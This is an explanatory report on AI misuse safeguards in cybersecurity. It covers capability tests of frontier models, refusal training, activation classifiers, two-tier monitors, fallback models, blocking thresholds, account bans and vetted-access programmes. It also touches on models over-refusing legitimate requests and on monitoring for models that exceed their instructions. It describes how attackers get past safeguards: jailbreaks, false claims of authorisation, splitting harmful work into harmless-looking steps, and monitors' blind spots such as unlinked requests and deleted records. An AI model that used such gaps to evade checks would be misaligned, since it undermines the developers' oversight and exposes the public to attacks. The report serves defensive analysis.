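# Misuse safeguards and attacker adaptation in AI-enabled cybercrime

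## What developers restrict and what attackers want

OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that build large AI models limit the help those models give to people who break into computers. Their safeguards include training models to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, closing abusers' accounts and reserving the strongest capabilities for vetted customers. Attackers respond by disguising their requests, opening new accounts or moving to another model, and developers then adjust their safeguards.

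Hacking is hard to restrict because most of the skills it involves are dual use, meaning useful to both attackers and defenders. A software company must find the flaws in its product before it can fix them, and an intruder looks for the same flaws with much the same methods. An AI developer that blocked every question about software flaws would also refuse to help the people who fix them.

A developer's control over a model depends on where the model runs. Users reach a hosted model over the internet, and it runs on computers that the developer or a partner controls, so the developer can inspect, refuse and log requests and trace them to an account. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot filter requests or see what users do. The refusals learned in training remain, but users can remove them with further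 training. Users may also try to jailbreak either kind of model, which means prompting it in a way that gets past its safeguards.

### The stages of an intrusion

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, divides an attack into seven steps, from reconnaissance to control of the victim's network. Five broader stages, which also cover what happens after the intruder has control, are enough to show where a model can help.

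| Stage | What the attacker does | Where a model can help |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Gathers information on organisations, their staff and their exposed systems | Sorting public information; searching software for flaws |
| Getting in | Deceives an employee, uses a stolen password or attacks a software flaw | Writing believable messages in many languages; developing exploits |
| Spreading | Collects more passwords, gains higher privileges and moves to other machines | Making sense of an unfamiliar network and choosing the next step |
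| Taking data | Locates valuable files and copies them out | Searching, translating and ranking large numbers of documents |
| Extorting or spying | Demands payment, or stays hidden and keeps collecting | Drafting demands and handling negotiations; summarising what the files contain |

An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. If the people who could fix the flaw do not yet know about it, both the flaw and the exploit are called zero-days. Zero-days are valuable because no patch exists, but many intrusions need only an old flaw that nobody patched or a reused password.

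Until recently, models mostly gave advice and people did the work. Current models can also act as agents that run commands, read the results and choose the next step, so one system may carry an attack through several stages. Many of the individual steps look harmless. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into something harmful. A safeguard that checks one request at a time can miss the combined harm.

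Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than with the other tools available. A model can take part in an attack without providing much uplift. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK government's cyber defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), drew this distinction in November 2026. The agency found that attackers using AI agents were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that gave them no new capability. The attackers had gained speed, scale and persistence, at lower cost. These gains are still uplift, though of a different kind from enabling an attack that nobody could have mounted before.

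### Three kinds of attacker

Novices have little technical skill or money. They can follow instructions and buy ready-made tools, but get stuck when something fails unexpectedly. They want a model to supply the expertise they lack, and one that can diagnose errors or run the whole operation is most useful to them.

Organised criminals already know how to make money from intrusions, and they can hire specialists or buy stolen passwords for the parts they do badly. Their interest in a model is largely commercial. A model that lets the same few people attack more victims, or replaces someone they would otherwise pay, is worth having even if they learn nothing from it.

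State-backed groups work for governments or with their support. They have trained staff, money and time, and often pursue a particular target for intelligence or sabotage rather than profit. A model can free their experts from routine work. The most capable models might also supply more zero-days than those experts could find unaided.

These groups overlap, since criminals sell tools to novices and some governments use criminals as contractors. In the Astra system card, OpenAI separates attackers into only two groups, well-resourced actors and smaller operations. For each, it assesses whether the model reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort needed to find flaws, develop exploits, link the steps and sustain an intrusion.

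### Denying, raising the cost, exposing

A safeguard can affect an attacker in three ways. It can deny the attacker a capability entirely. It can make the capability harder to obtain, so that the attacker gets it later, with more money or skill, or in a weaker form. Or it can expose the attacker by leaving a record that the developer can use to close the account, warn victims or pass evidence to the police.

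Denial is the most demanding of these because it requires that the safeguard hold against every attempt and that no other model or tool can do the job. If a rival's model or a free program gives the same help, a refusal by one company's model does not stop the attacker, though it may delay them by a few hours.

Whether a few hours' delay matters depends on the attacker. A novice may give up after a few refusals. A criminal group will weigh the extra work against the expected profit, and a government with a salaried team can spend weeks on it. Even then, delay has some value, because the software maker may patch the flaw the team planned to exploit. If detected, an espionage group may care less about losing an account than about an investigator learning whom it was targeting.

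These effects can conflict. Strict refusals make a hosted model harder for attackers to use, but they also give attackers a reason to switch to an open-weight model, where no developer can monitor them. Counts of refusals or closed accounts are therefore a poor measure of what attackers went on to achieve, because a developer sees activity on its own service but seldom what a banned user did next.

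### Why the matter became urgent in 2026

For years these questions had modest stakes because the models were poor hackers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models could barely finish beginner-level tasks in 2024, and none could complete an expert-level task before April 2025.

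In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which did far better. One part of the testing used 95 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model has to break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded on the expert tasks 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, compared with 52.4% for the older GPT-5.4. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is within the margin of error, and AISI's earlier report on Mythos Preview gave it 73%, so differences of a few points mean little.

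Separate tasks of this kind leave out the hard part of a real intrusion, which is linking dozens of steps. To test this, AISI had built a simulated company network, or cyber range, called "The Last Ones". An attacker who starts with access to the network, but no passwords, must complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10; no earlier model had done so. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across its ten attempts, including those it did not finish.

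The simulated network was an easy target because it had no active defenders and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to them, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to a small group, while GPT-5.5 was generally available with safeguards that AISI was able to jailbreak.

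The April figures were out of date within weeks. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts it also solved a second range, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had solved before. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares these results with a longer trend. AISI measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing a little under threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above even the faster trend. The size of the gap is uncertain because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all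 of them every time.

In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and set out the sceptics' case. One point was that GPT-5.5 was about as capable on a range of tests, yet its public launch had brought no catastrophe. That is a fair objection to the more dramatic forecasts, but it does not explain why there was no catastrophe. The safeguards may have held, attackers may have been slow to adopt the model, or skill in simulations may carry over poorly to defended networks.

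Evidence about actual attacks remained ambiguous into the autumn. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were patching unusual numbers of flaws, but experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

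### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the safeguards a model must have according to its level of dangerous capability. Models up to and including GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the "High" level for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for a model in development. It confirmed the rating, its first at that level, in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

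A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-day flaws and develop working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish.

OpenAI tested Astra on a widely used browser and an operating system, both hardened, meaning that their makers or owners had added protections against attack. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control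 within 12 hours. Both attacks used previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then disclosed to the maintainers.

OpenAI tested its own model, so an outside tester's results are a useful comparison. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, set Astra 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* records no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which seems at odds with OpenAI's browser result. The two companies may define "hardened" differently, and OpenAI let its model use a very large amount of computing power. Astra was also hardly better than its predecessor at Irregular's evasion tasks, at 52% against 51%, which is mildly good news for safeguards and defences that rely on exposing an attacker.

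AISI had meanwhile built harder ranges. The most difficult, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra, the later model, solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also notes that no security team was watching the simulated network and that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start.

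AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, and it warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards active, as they are in public products. The exploit-development results that OpenAI published for Astra came from the configuration for Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defensive security work, rather than from the default product. Testers work this way to learn what an attacker would gain if every safeguard failed. The results measure the model's ability, but a customer who types the same instructions into the public version may get a refusal, trigger a filter or lose their account. Finding out how often that happens, and how much effort it takes to get around the safeguards, requires tests in which the safeguards are on and someone is trying to defeat them.

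## How a model and its filters block hacking requests

Suppose a user asks a hosted model to turn a known flaw in a company's mail server into a working exploit. The user may be an intruder or a penetration tester, someone companies pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. The response depends on the developer's written policy and how the developer trained the model to treat such requests. It also depends on classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that judge whether a request, an answer or the model's internal activity is harmful. Some classifiers run while the model is still writing, so the layers overlap in time, but each does a different job and can fail in a different way.

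### The written policy

A developer has to decide which requests to stop before it can train or tune its safeguards. Anthropic published its decisions for Claude Fable 5, the version of its Mythos 5 model for the general public. The company sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system | Block |
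| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit; attacking a company's network to test it | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Listing an organisation's publicly visible systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Fixing a known flaw; analysing logs after an attack | Allow; a block is probably an error |

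The mail-server request is for an exploit, which puts it in the second category, so Fable 5 should block it whoever is asking.

According to Anthropic, the prohibited items all help attackers far more than defenders, though some have legitimate uses. For example, defenders regularly practise evading detection software to test it. Anthropic prohibits help with this anyway, because the potential harm is high and real attackers often use the same methods.

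High-risk dual use is harder to police because the wording of a request may reveal nothing about its purpose. A penetration tester and an intruder can type the same sentence to get the same exploit, but only the tester has the owner's permission. The model cannot verify that permission, and an attacker can also claim to have a contract. Models differ in how readily they accept such claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which replaced the earlier pair in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model. In the public version, Anthropic blocks these requests for everyone and offers vetted users a separate route.

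Even categories that look far apart can require context to tell apart. Under Anthropic's policy, analyzing malware to learn what it does is benign, but debugging malware so that it runs properly is prohibited. Both users might paste in the same code and differ only in what they ask for next, and a dishonest user can describe debugging as analysis.

Anthropic had particular trouble deciding which searches for unknown flaws to block. It wanted to allow searches for flaws that many other available models could find, since defenders benefit from fixing those quickly, but block searches for flaws that only Fable 5 could find. This rule is difficult to apply in advance because a request to check a program looks the same whether the program contains an easy flaw, a very obscure one or none. The line also shifts whenever another company releases a better model. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic relaxed the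 rule and now allows all users to look for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program. Otherwise the safeguards aim to block the same risky uses as before.

Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers do not cover fraud or the deception of employees when no malware or other technical element is involved. Separate classifiers cover some neighbouring subjects, not all of which Anthropic regards as harmful. But attackers often get into a network by deceiving an employee, and the message they use may contain nothing technical. A developer that divides harms by subject therefore has to make sure that its filters leave no gaps between adjacent subjects.

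### Refusals trained into the model

A model learns to write code from a vast amount of text, and nothing in that process prevents it from writing an exploit. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests by giving it many sample requests and rewarding responses that follow their policy. The model learns a general tendency from these examples, so it can recognise a harmful request in new wording, but it can fail when a request differs too much from the examples.

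An agent must be able to refuse partway through a task as well as at the start, because a harmful purpose may become apparent only after it has run several commands. Since GPT-5.5, OpenAI's training has included partly artificial work environments in which the model has to act safely as well as answer safely. OpenAI also trains its models to resist jailbreaks, many of them written by automated attackers. Even so, when OpenAI tested Astra with every other safeguard off, it refused only 91.5% of a deliberately difficult set of cyber jailbreaks.

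OpenAI gave Astra two refusal boundaries. Under the standard one, the model helps with many dual-use tasks. Under the stricter one, which OpenAI applies to accounts it rates as higher risk, the model refuses most of them. An account's history is some evidence of its owner's intentions, which a request alone doesn't show. But the stricter boundary helps only once OpenAI has a reason to suspect the account. An attacker with a new account, or a stolen one with a good record, would start under the standard boundary.

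A developer could make a model refuse more attacks by making it refuse more requests of every kind. GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in the GPT-6 family, resists jailbreaks better than earlier models, but OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse, even when the request is legitimate. A high refusal rate on attacks is good evidence for a safeguard only when considered with the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests.

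Trained refusals also don't necessarily improve with each release. Across harmful requests of all kinds, not only hacking, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Relying on the model to refuse also has a weakness that more training can reduce but probably not remove. The same model has to follow the user's instructions and decide whether it should, so an attacker always has direct access to the system that makes the decision. Classifiers take part of that decision away from the model.

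### Classifiers and monitors

Some classifiers analyze text, while others analyze activations, the numbers that the main model computes internally as it processes a request and generates each word of an answer. Certain patterns in these numbers tend to accompany harmful content, and a developer can train a classifier to detect them. Because the main model has already computed the numbers, checking them takes little extra computation.

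OpenAI first used activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 and kept them for Astra, where they cover higher-risk uses. If the mail-server request got past Astra's trained refusal in such a setting, the sequence would run roughly as follows:

1. Astra begins its answer, which appears on the user's screen piece by piece.
2. An activation classifier detects a pattern suggesting that harmful content may be coming.
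3. The system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content.
4. If the check confirms the harm, the system blocks the answer. If not, the text starts flowing again.

The pause lets OpenAI use a sensitive detector, because a false alarm that the second check corrects delays the user only briefly and loses no work. The main drawback is that activation patterns differ between models. A classifier that worked well on GPT-5.6 may not work as well on its successor, so OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers again for each model.

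OpenAI also runs a two-tier monitor on all conversations. In the first tier, fast classifiers detect whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, but don't assess whether it is harmful. If any of them flags a conversation, it goes to the second tier, a model OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, which is trained to identify where a response belongs in a written list of threats. The reasoner blocks responses in the high-risk parts of the list.

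Running a reasoning model on every conversation would be slow and expensive, so the monitor uses it only on conversations that a topic filter has flagged. This means the reasoning model can't catch anything the filter misses. To take invented numbers, if the filter flags 98% of harmful conversations and the reasoning model blocks 95% of those, the monitor stops 93.1% overall. Even a perfect reasoning model could not raise that above 98%. Letting any one of several topic classifiers flag a conversation is therefore a sensible precaution, although it sends more innocent conversations for review.

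The monitor is deliberately stricter than the model. Outside OpenAI's trusted-access programme, it restricts some assistance that Astra's training would permit, such as running large-scale automated searches for software flaws and developing exploits that work in combination. The monitor may therefore block an answer that Astra would otherwise have given a penetration tester.

Another monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions. It addresses accidents more than misuse, but users may not notice which kind of check stopped their work. OpenAI warned before the launch that its checks could interrupt legitimate tasks, including long-running ones with no obvious connection to security.

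Anthropic's system for Fable 5.1 works similarly. A probe, a small classifier that reads activations, screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the conversation, and the system combines the outputs of both to decide whether to block. To train these classifiers, Anthropic started with examples of forbidden exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then repeatedly added new attacks from its own automated red-teamers, which are systems built to defeat the safeguards. It gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by agents because it believes they make widespread abuse possible.

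The second-stage models at both companies judge meaning better than a keyword filter would. But neither they nor the main model can check for a signed contract, so a plausible account of an authorised test may mislead them too.

### Handing the request to a weaker model

When Anthropic's classifiers for Fable flag a request, most versions of the product pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and the user receives that model's response instead of the usual refusal or an answer that breaks off. Anthropic announced this system in June in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which presents it as part of how the company could release such a capable model safely and quickly.

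Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained the arrangement by saying that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic later made a more limited claim, that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker no uplift on cyber tasks beyond what Opus 4.8 already gives. The classifiers fired consistently throughout Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8. The uplift from Opus 4.8 could still be considerable, depending on the task and the attacker.

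The conclusion also depends on the classifiers flagging the requests. Ordinary capability tests contain openly offensive tasks, which are the easiest for a classifier to recognise. If an attacker disguised a request well enough to avoid a flag, it would go to Fable 5.1 instead of the weaker fallback model. Deliberate attacks are a better test of this, and the evidence from them is fairly encouraging for Anthropic. The software blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every time attackers obtained forbidden help in Anthropic's own attack tests, it came from the fallback model.

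With fallback, someone whose harmless question trips the classifier still gets a competent answer, which is usually better than nothing. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said the model's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, and it covers biology and other subjects as well as hacking.

An average over all sessions can also hide a larger loss for people who do demanding technical work. According to paddo, many users were convinced in July that Anthropic had made Fable 5 less intelligent. An outside tester found that the model had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later published a comparison on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with looser safeguards. Anthropic attributed the gap to its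 cyber safeguards, although the tasks did not involve hacking.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, again describes a single underlying model offered as two products. The public gets Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and approved organisations can get Mythos.

### The safety margin

These classifiers typically score each request, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking begins. Malicious and harmless requests overlap in the middle of the range, so no threshold separates them cleanly. A cautious developer sets the threshold low enough to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, because a few among them are harmful. Anthropic calls this band the safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, so a security-related request has to look very clearly safe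 to get through.

The effect is easiest to see with numbers, all of them invented here. A service receives 100,000 requests about computer security, of which 1% are malicious. That makes 1,000 malicious requests and 99,000 harmless ones. The developer compares two settings:

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malicious requests that the classifier misses | 20% | 5% |
| Share of harmless requests that it blocks | 1% | 8% |
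| **Malicious requests that pass** | 1,000 × 0.20 = **200** | 1,000 × 0.05 = **50** |
| **Harmless requests blocked** | 99,000 × 0.01 = **990** | 99,000 × 0.08 = **7,920** |

Moving to the wide margin stops another 150 malicious requests but also blocks another 6,930 harmless ones, or about 46 for each additional malicious request stopped. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the malicious requests would have produced. Most people would accept it if it prevented exploits for hospital systems, but it would frustrate thousands of customers for little benefit if the attackers could have found the same material with a search engine.

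Most of the blocked requests are harmless under either setting, 55% with the narrow margin and 89% with the wide one. The classifier judges the great majority of requests correctly, but harmless requests are so much more common that the ones it blocks by mistake outnumber the malicious ones it stops. If only one request in a thousand were malicious, the wide margin would stop just 15 more malicious requests than the narrow one and block 6,993 more harmless ones, about 466 for each. A developer that does not know how much of its traffic is malicious cannot tell how many more harmless requests the wide margin would block for each additional malicious one it stops.

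Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the developer has to build a classifier that better separates malicious requests from harmless ones. In the invented example, an improved classifier might still miss 5% of malicious requests but block only 3% of harmless ones, cutting mistaken blocks from 7,920 to 2,970. Fable 5.1's classifier may have improved in a similar way. Anthropic says it chose a wider margin because of the model's greater hacking ability, yet it also reports fewer false positives (blocks on uses the classifier is not supposed to stop) than Fable 5 had at launch. False positives are still more common than with Opus 5.

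A developer can tolerate more mistaken blocks if a fallback model still gives the user a slightly worse answer than if the user gets no answer. That probably makes a wide margin easier for Anthropic to justify commercially, though not to a customer who bought Fable for exactly the tasks that keep going to Opus.

### Why developers use several layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's approach as "defense in depth", the old security idea that no single barrier has to be perfect if an attacker must get through several. Extra barriers add less protection if they fail on the same requests.

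Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model's trained refusals miss 10% of malicious requests and a classifier misses 5%. If the two fail independently, both miss only 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%, or 5 requests in every 1,000. But if every request the classifier misses also gets past the model, 5% get through, or 50 in every 1,000, and the refusals add no protection beyond the classifier's. Each layer's published miss rate would be the same in both cases, so working out how many requests get past both requires measuring the classifier on the requests the model fails to refuse.

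The main model and its filters are likely to miss some of the same hacking requests. A disguise or false claim of authorisation that deceives the model may also deceive a classifier that reads the same words. Two systems that learned from the same examples are also likely to share gaps. Attackers add to the problem by keeping the requests that work and dropping the rest.

Developers try to reduce the overlap between the layers' errors by giving each layer different evidence and training. An activation classifier examines the model's internal state, a monitor can read the finished answer, and an account's history shows what the user did last week. OpenAI trained Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers and later checks in order to "decorrelate" them, meaning to make their errors less alike. The layers are still unlikely to be completely independent. An activation classifier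 gets its evidence from the model it checks, so if the model does not represent a request as suspicious, its activations may contain little to detect.

One safeguard can make up for weakness in another, as a recent case from biology rather than hacking shows. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of OpenAI's newest flagship model before its November release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, asked the model for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. An early version rarely refused when the biological classifiers were switched off, but versions with the full set of safeguards refused every time. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all the requests even without the classifiers.

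The classifiers worked, but they also hid the fault. Testing only the finished product would have shown a perfect record, even though one layer was doing all the blocking. This is a strong argument for testing layers separately as well as together, and it applies equally to hacking. OpenAI also has more to protect now. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion GPT-6.2 Sol are rated Critical for cybersecurity. In the previous generation, only Astra had that rating, and GPT-6 Sol used the safeguards designed for GPT-5.6.

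Adding layers also blocks more harmless requests, because each request has to get past all of them. If one layer wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests and another wrongly blocks 3%, together they block almost 5% when their mistakes are independent. Independence helps against attackers, but it also means the layers rarely block the same harmless requests, so their error rates nearly add up.

Layered safeguards are also less effective against someone who keeps trying. If the layers together miss 0.5% of hacking requests, a single attempt almost always fails, but the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is about 10%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may do better. However, 20 blocked requests for exploits leave a conspicuous trail, which helps the developer.

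Attackers who split the work into harmless-looking steps are much harder to detect. To help catch them, OpenAI has given its monitors access to more of higher-risk users' activity, and both companies review activity afterwards, which they call offline monitoring or detection. This review comes too late to withhold an exploit the user already has, but the companies can still use it to connect the steps, identify the account behind them and block further requests.

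## Account bans, vetted access and blocked defenders

Some harmful projects contain no harmful requests. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) gives the example of fraudsters who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used a model at each stage of recruitment. Drafting a cover letter and preparing for an interview are ordinary tasks, so a filter that judged each request separately would have had no reason to block either. Only someone who could see the requests together would notice the fraud.

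An intruder's requests may look just as ordinary when viewed one at a time, and a suspicious request, such as the one for a mail-server exploit, may come from a penetration tester. Developers therefore also set limits based on who the user is. They restrict or close accounts whose history looks dangerous and relax the limits for people they have vetted.

### Linking one user's requests

A developer can identify attackers with more confidence if it can link their requests. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, and that an attacker is three times as likely as any other user to send a certain kind of mildly suspicious request. One such request raises the chance that the account is an attacker's from 0.1% to 0.3%, which is far too low to act on. If each request counts as independent evidence, six raise it to 42% and eight to 87%. If the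 same eight requests came from eight apparently unconnected accounts, the developer would put the chance at only 0.3% for each account.

The calculation works only where attackers and other users behave differently. A penetration tester sends much the same requests as an intruder, so eight requests are hardly better than one for telling them apart. Linking requests is a good way to separate both from ordinary programmers, but to distinguish the tester from the intruder, the developer needs evidence about the person.

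Brown and colleagues measured how much linking helps. They took harmful questions that well-guarded models normally refuse and disguised them in two ways, as ordinary jailbreaks and as sets of smaller questions that each looked harmless. Llama Guard, a small open-weight classifier, first judged each request on its own. Its score was the chance that it rated a random harmful request as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. It scored 0.71 on the jailbreaks and 0.60 on the smaller questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

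The researchers then had the system judge simulated users instead of single requests. It rated each request a user had sent and passed up to 30 of the most suspicious together to a model, which decided whether the user was harmful. Linking requests this way raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86 when the larger Llama 3 70B made the decision, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the small classifier. This suggests that the deciding model must be capable enough to work out how the requests fit together.

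Keeping the most suspicious requests worked better than keeping the most recent ones, because an early warning sign stayed on file no matter how many requests the user made afterwards. It also needed only one extra model call for each new request. But false alarms rose sharply when only a small share of a user's requests were harmful. The main question set had just 50 questions, on biology rather than hacking, and the judges were weak by present standards, so the direction of the result is more informative than the exact figures.

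The method also assumes that the developer can trace each request to the person who made it. In practice, a developer sees accounts, and one person may have several accounts or share one with thousands of others.

### From a flag to a ban

In the Astra system card, OpenAI describes what it may do once an account's activity starts to look dangerous. For hacking, the process runs roughly like this:

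1. The monitoring systems flag an account whose activity has reached a set risk threshold.
2. An automated system reviews the account in more depth, and in some cases a person does too. They look for signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to combine exploits or to search for flaws on a large scale.
3. OpenAI may monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests or cut off its access to the strongest hacking capabilities. It may also prompt the user to apply for trusted access, its programme for vetted defenders.
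4. If the concern is serious enough, OpenAI suspends or bans the account.

The thresholds differ between products and change over time, and a serious case can skip stages. The intermediate measures are useful because the evidence is usually ambiguous. Someone who repeatedly tries to combine exploits could be a criminal or a researcher, and tighter limits or an invitation to apply for vetting would disrupt the researcher's work less than a ban. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool in a field where so much work is dual use.

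A banned user can open another account or go to a different company, so what the developer learned from the account may be more useful to others than the ban itself. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, Anthropic promised to notify the US government when it identifies significant patterns of misuse. It also promised to share its threat reports with government partners before publication and to let them test the safeguards it builds in response.

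Anthropic made no comparable promise in that post to tell rival developers which accounts it has closed. The post also announced joint work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to rate jailbreaks. That should help companies agree on which techniques are dangerous, but it would not help one company recognise a customer another has just banned.

### Shared accounts and missing records

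Many people use a model through another company's product, such as a coding assistant, and have no account with the model's developer. The product sends their requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), so a product with 50,000 users may look to the developer like a single business customer. If one of those users is an attacker, banning the customer would also cut off all the others.

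OpenAI addresses this with the safety identifier, a field in which the business can mark each request with a code for the user who sent it. OpenAI can then link that user's requests and act against that user alone. This depends on the business including the field, which OpenAI says customers "can" do, and on how well its sign-up process identifies users. If anyone can open a new account with the coding assistant in a minute, an attacker can get a new code just as quickly.

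Privacy agreements create another gap. Some business customers have "zero data retention", under which the developer does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. This protects trade secrets and client files, but it also removes the record an investigator would need to connect requests made on different days. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it decided to keep all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, including traffic that arrived through other companies' services, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. It promised to log all human access to the data, to delete almost all of it afterwards and not to train new models on it. By the end of a three-month intrusion, most of the record would already have been deleted.

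Anthropic soon relaxed the rule. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which lists data retention among the subjects of customer feedback, announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps the records in cloud storage controlled by the customer. By default, the customer, not Anthropic, does any human review. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn and let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero retention until then. A bank may well review its own staff's conversations carefully, and it knows better than Anthropic what those staff should be doing, but it sees only its own records. An attacker who uses accounts at several companies would be harder to spot if each company held only part of the evidence.

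Some API access has a similar weakness. OpenAI reports that certain API requests reach Astra without a lasting conversation identifier. Its misalignment monitor, which looks for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, can still check each request, but it cannot link them into a full sequence or pause the conversation automatically. OpenAI describes this limit only for the misalignment monitor, not for its separate monitor for customer misuse. Still, any system that tracks a project across several requests needs a way to link them.

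### Letting vetted defenders through

Developers ban users or tighten their limits after learning something bad about them, whereas trusted access programmes relax the safeguards for users once the developer has gathered evidence in their favour. The two companies run several such programmes.

| Programme | Who can join | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Selected organisations that secure critical software and infrastructure | Mythos models with cyber safeguards lifted |
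| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Security teams that apply and pass vetting | Fewer blocks on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models, with Mythos models to follow |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Approved individuals and organisations doing defensive work | General-purpose models with fewer blocks on security tasks |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Approved specialists who do advanced flaw research or attack testing | A model trained for security work that refuses much less |

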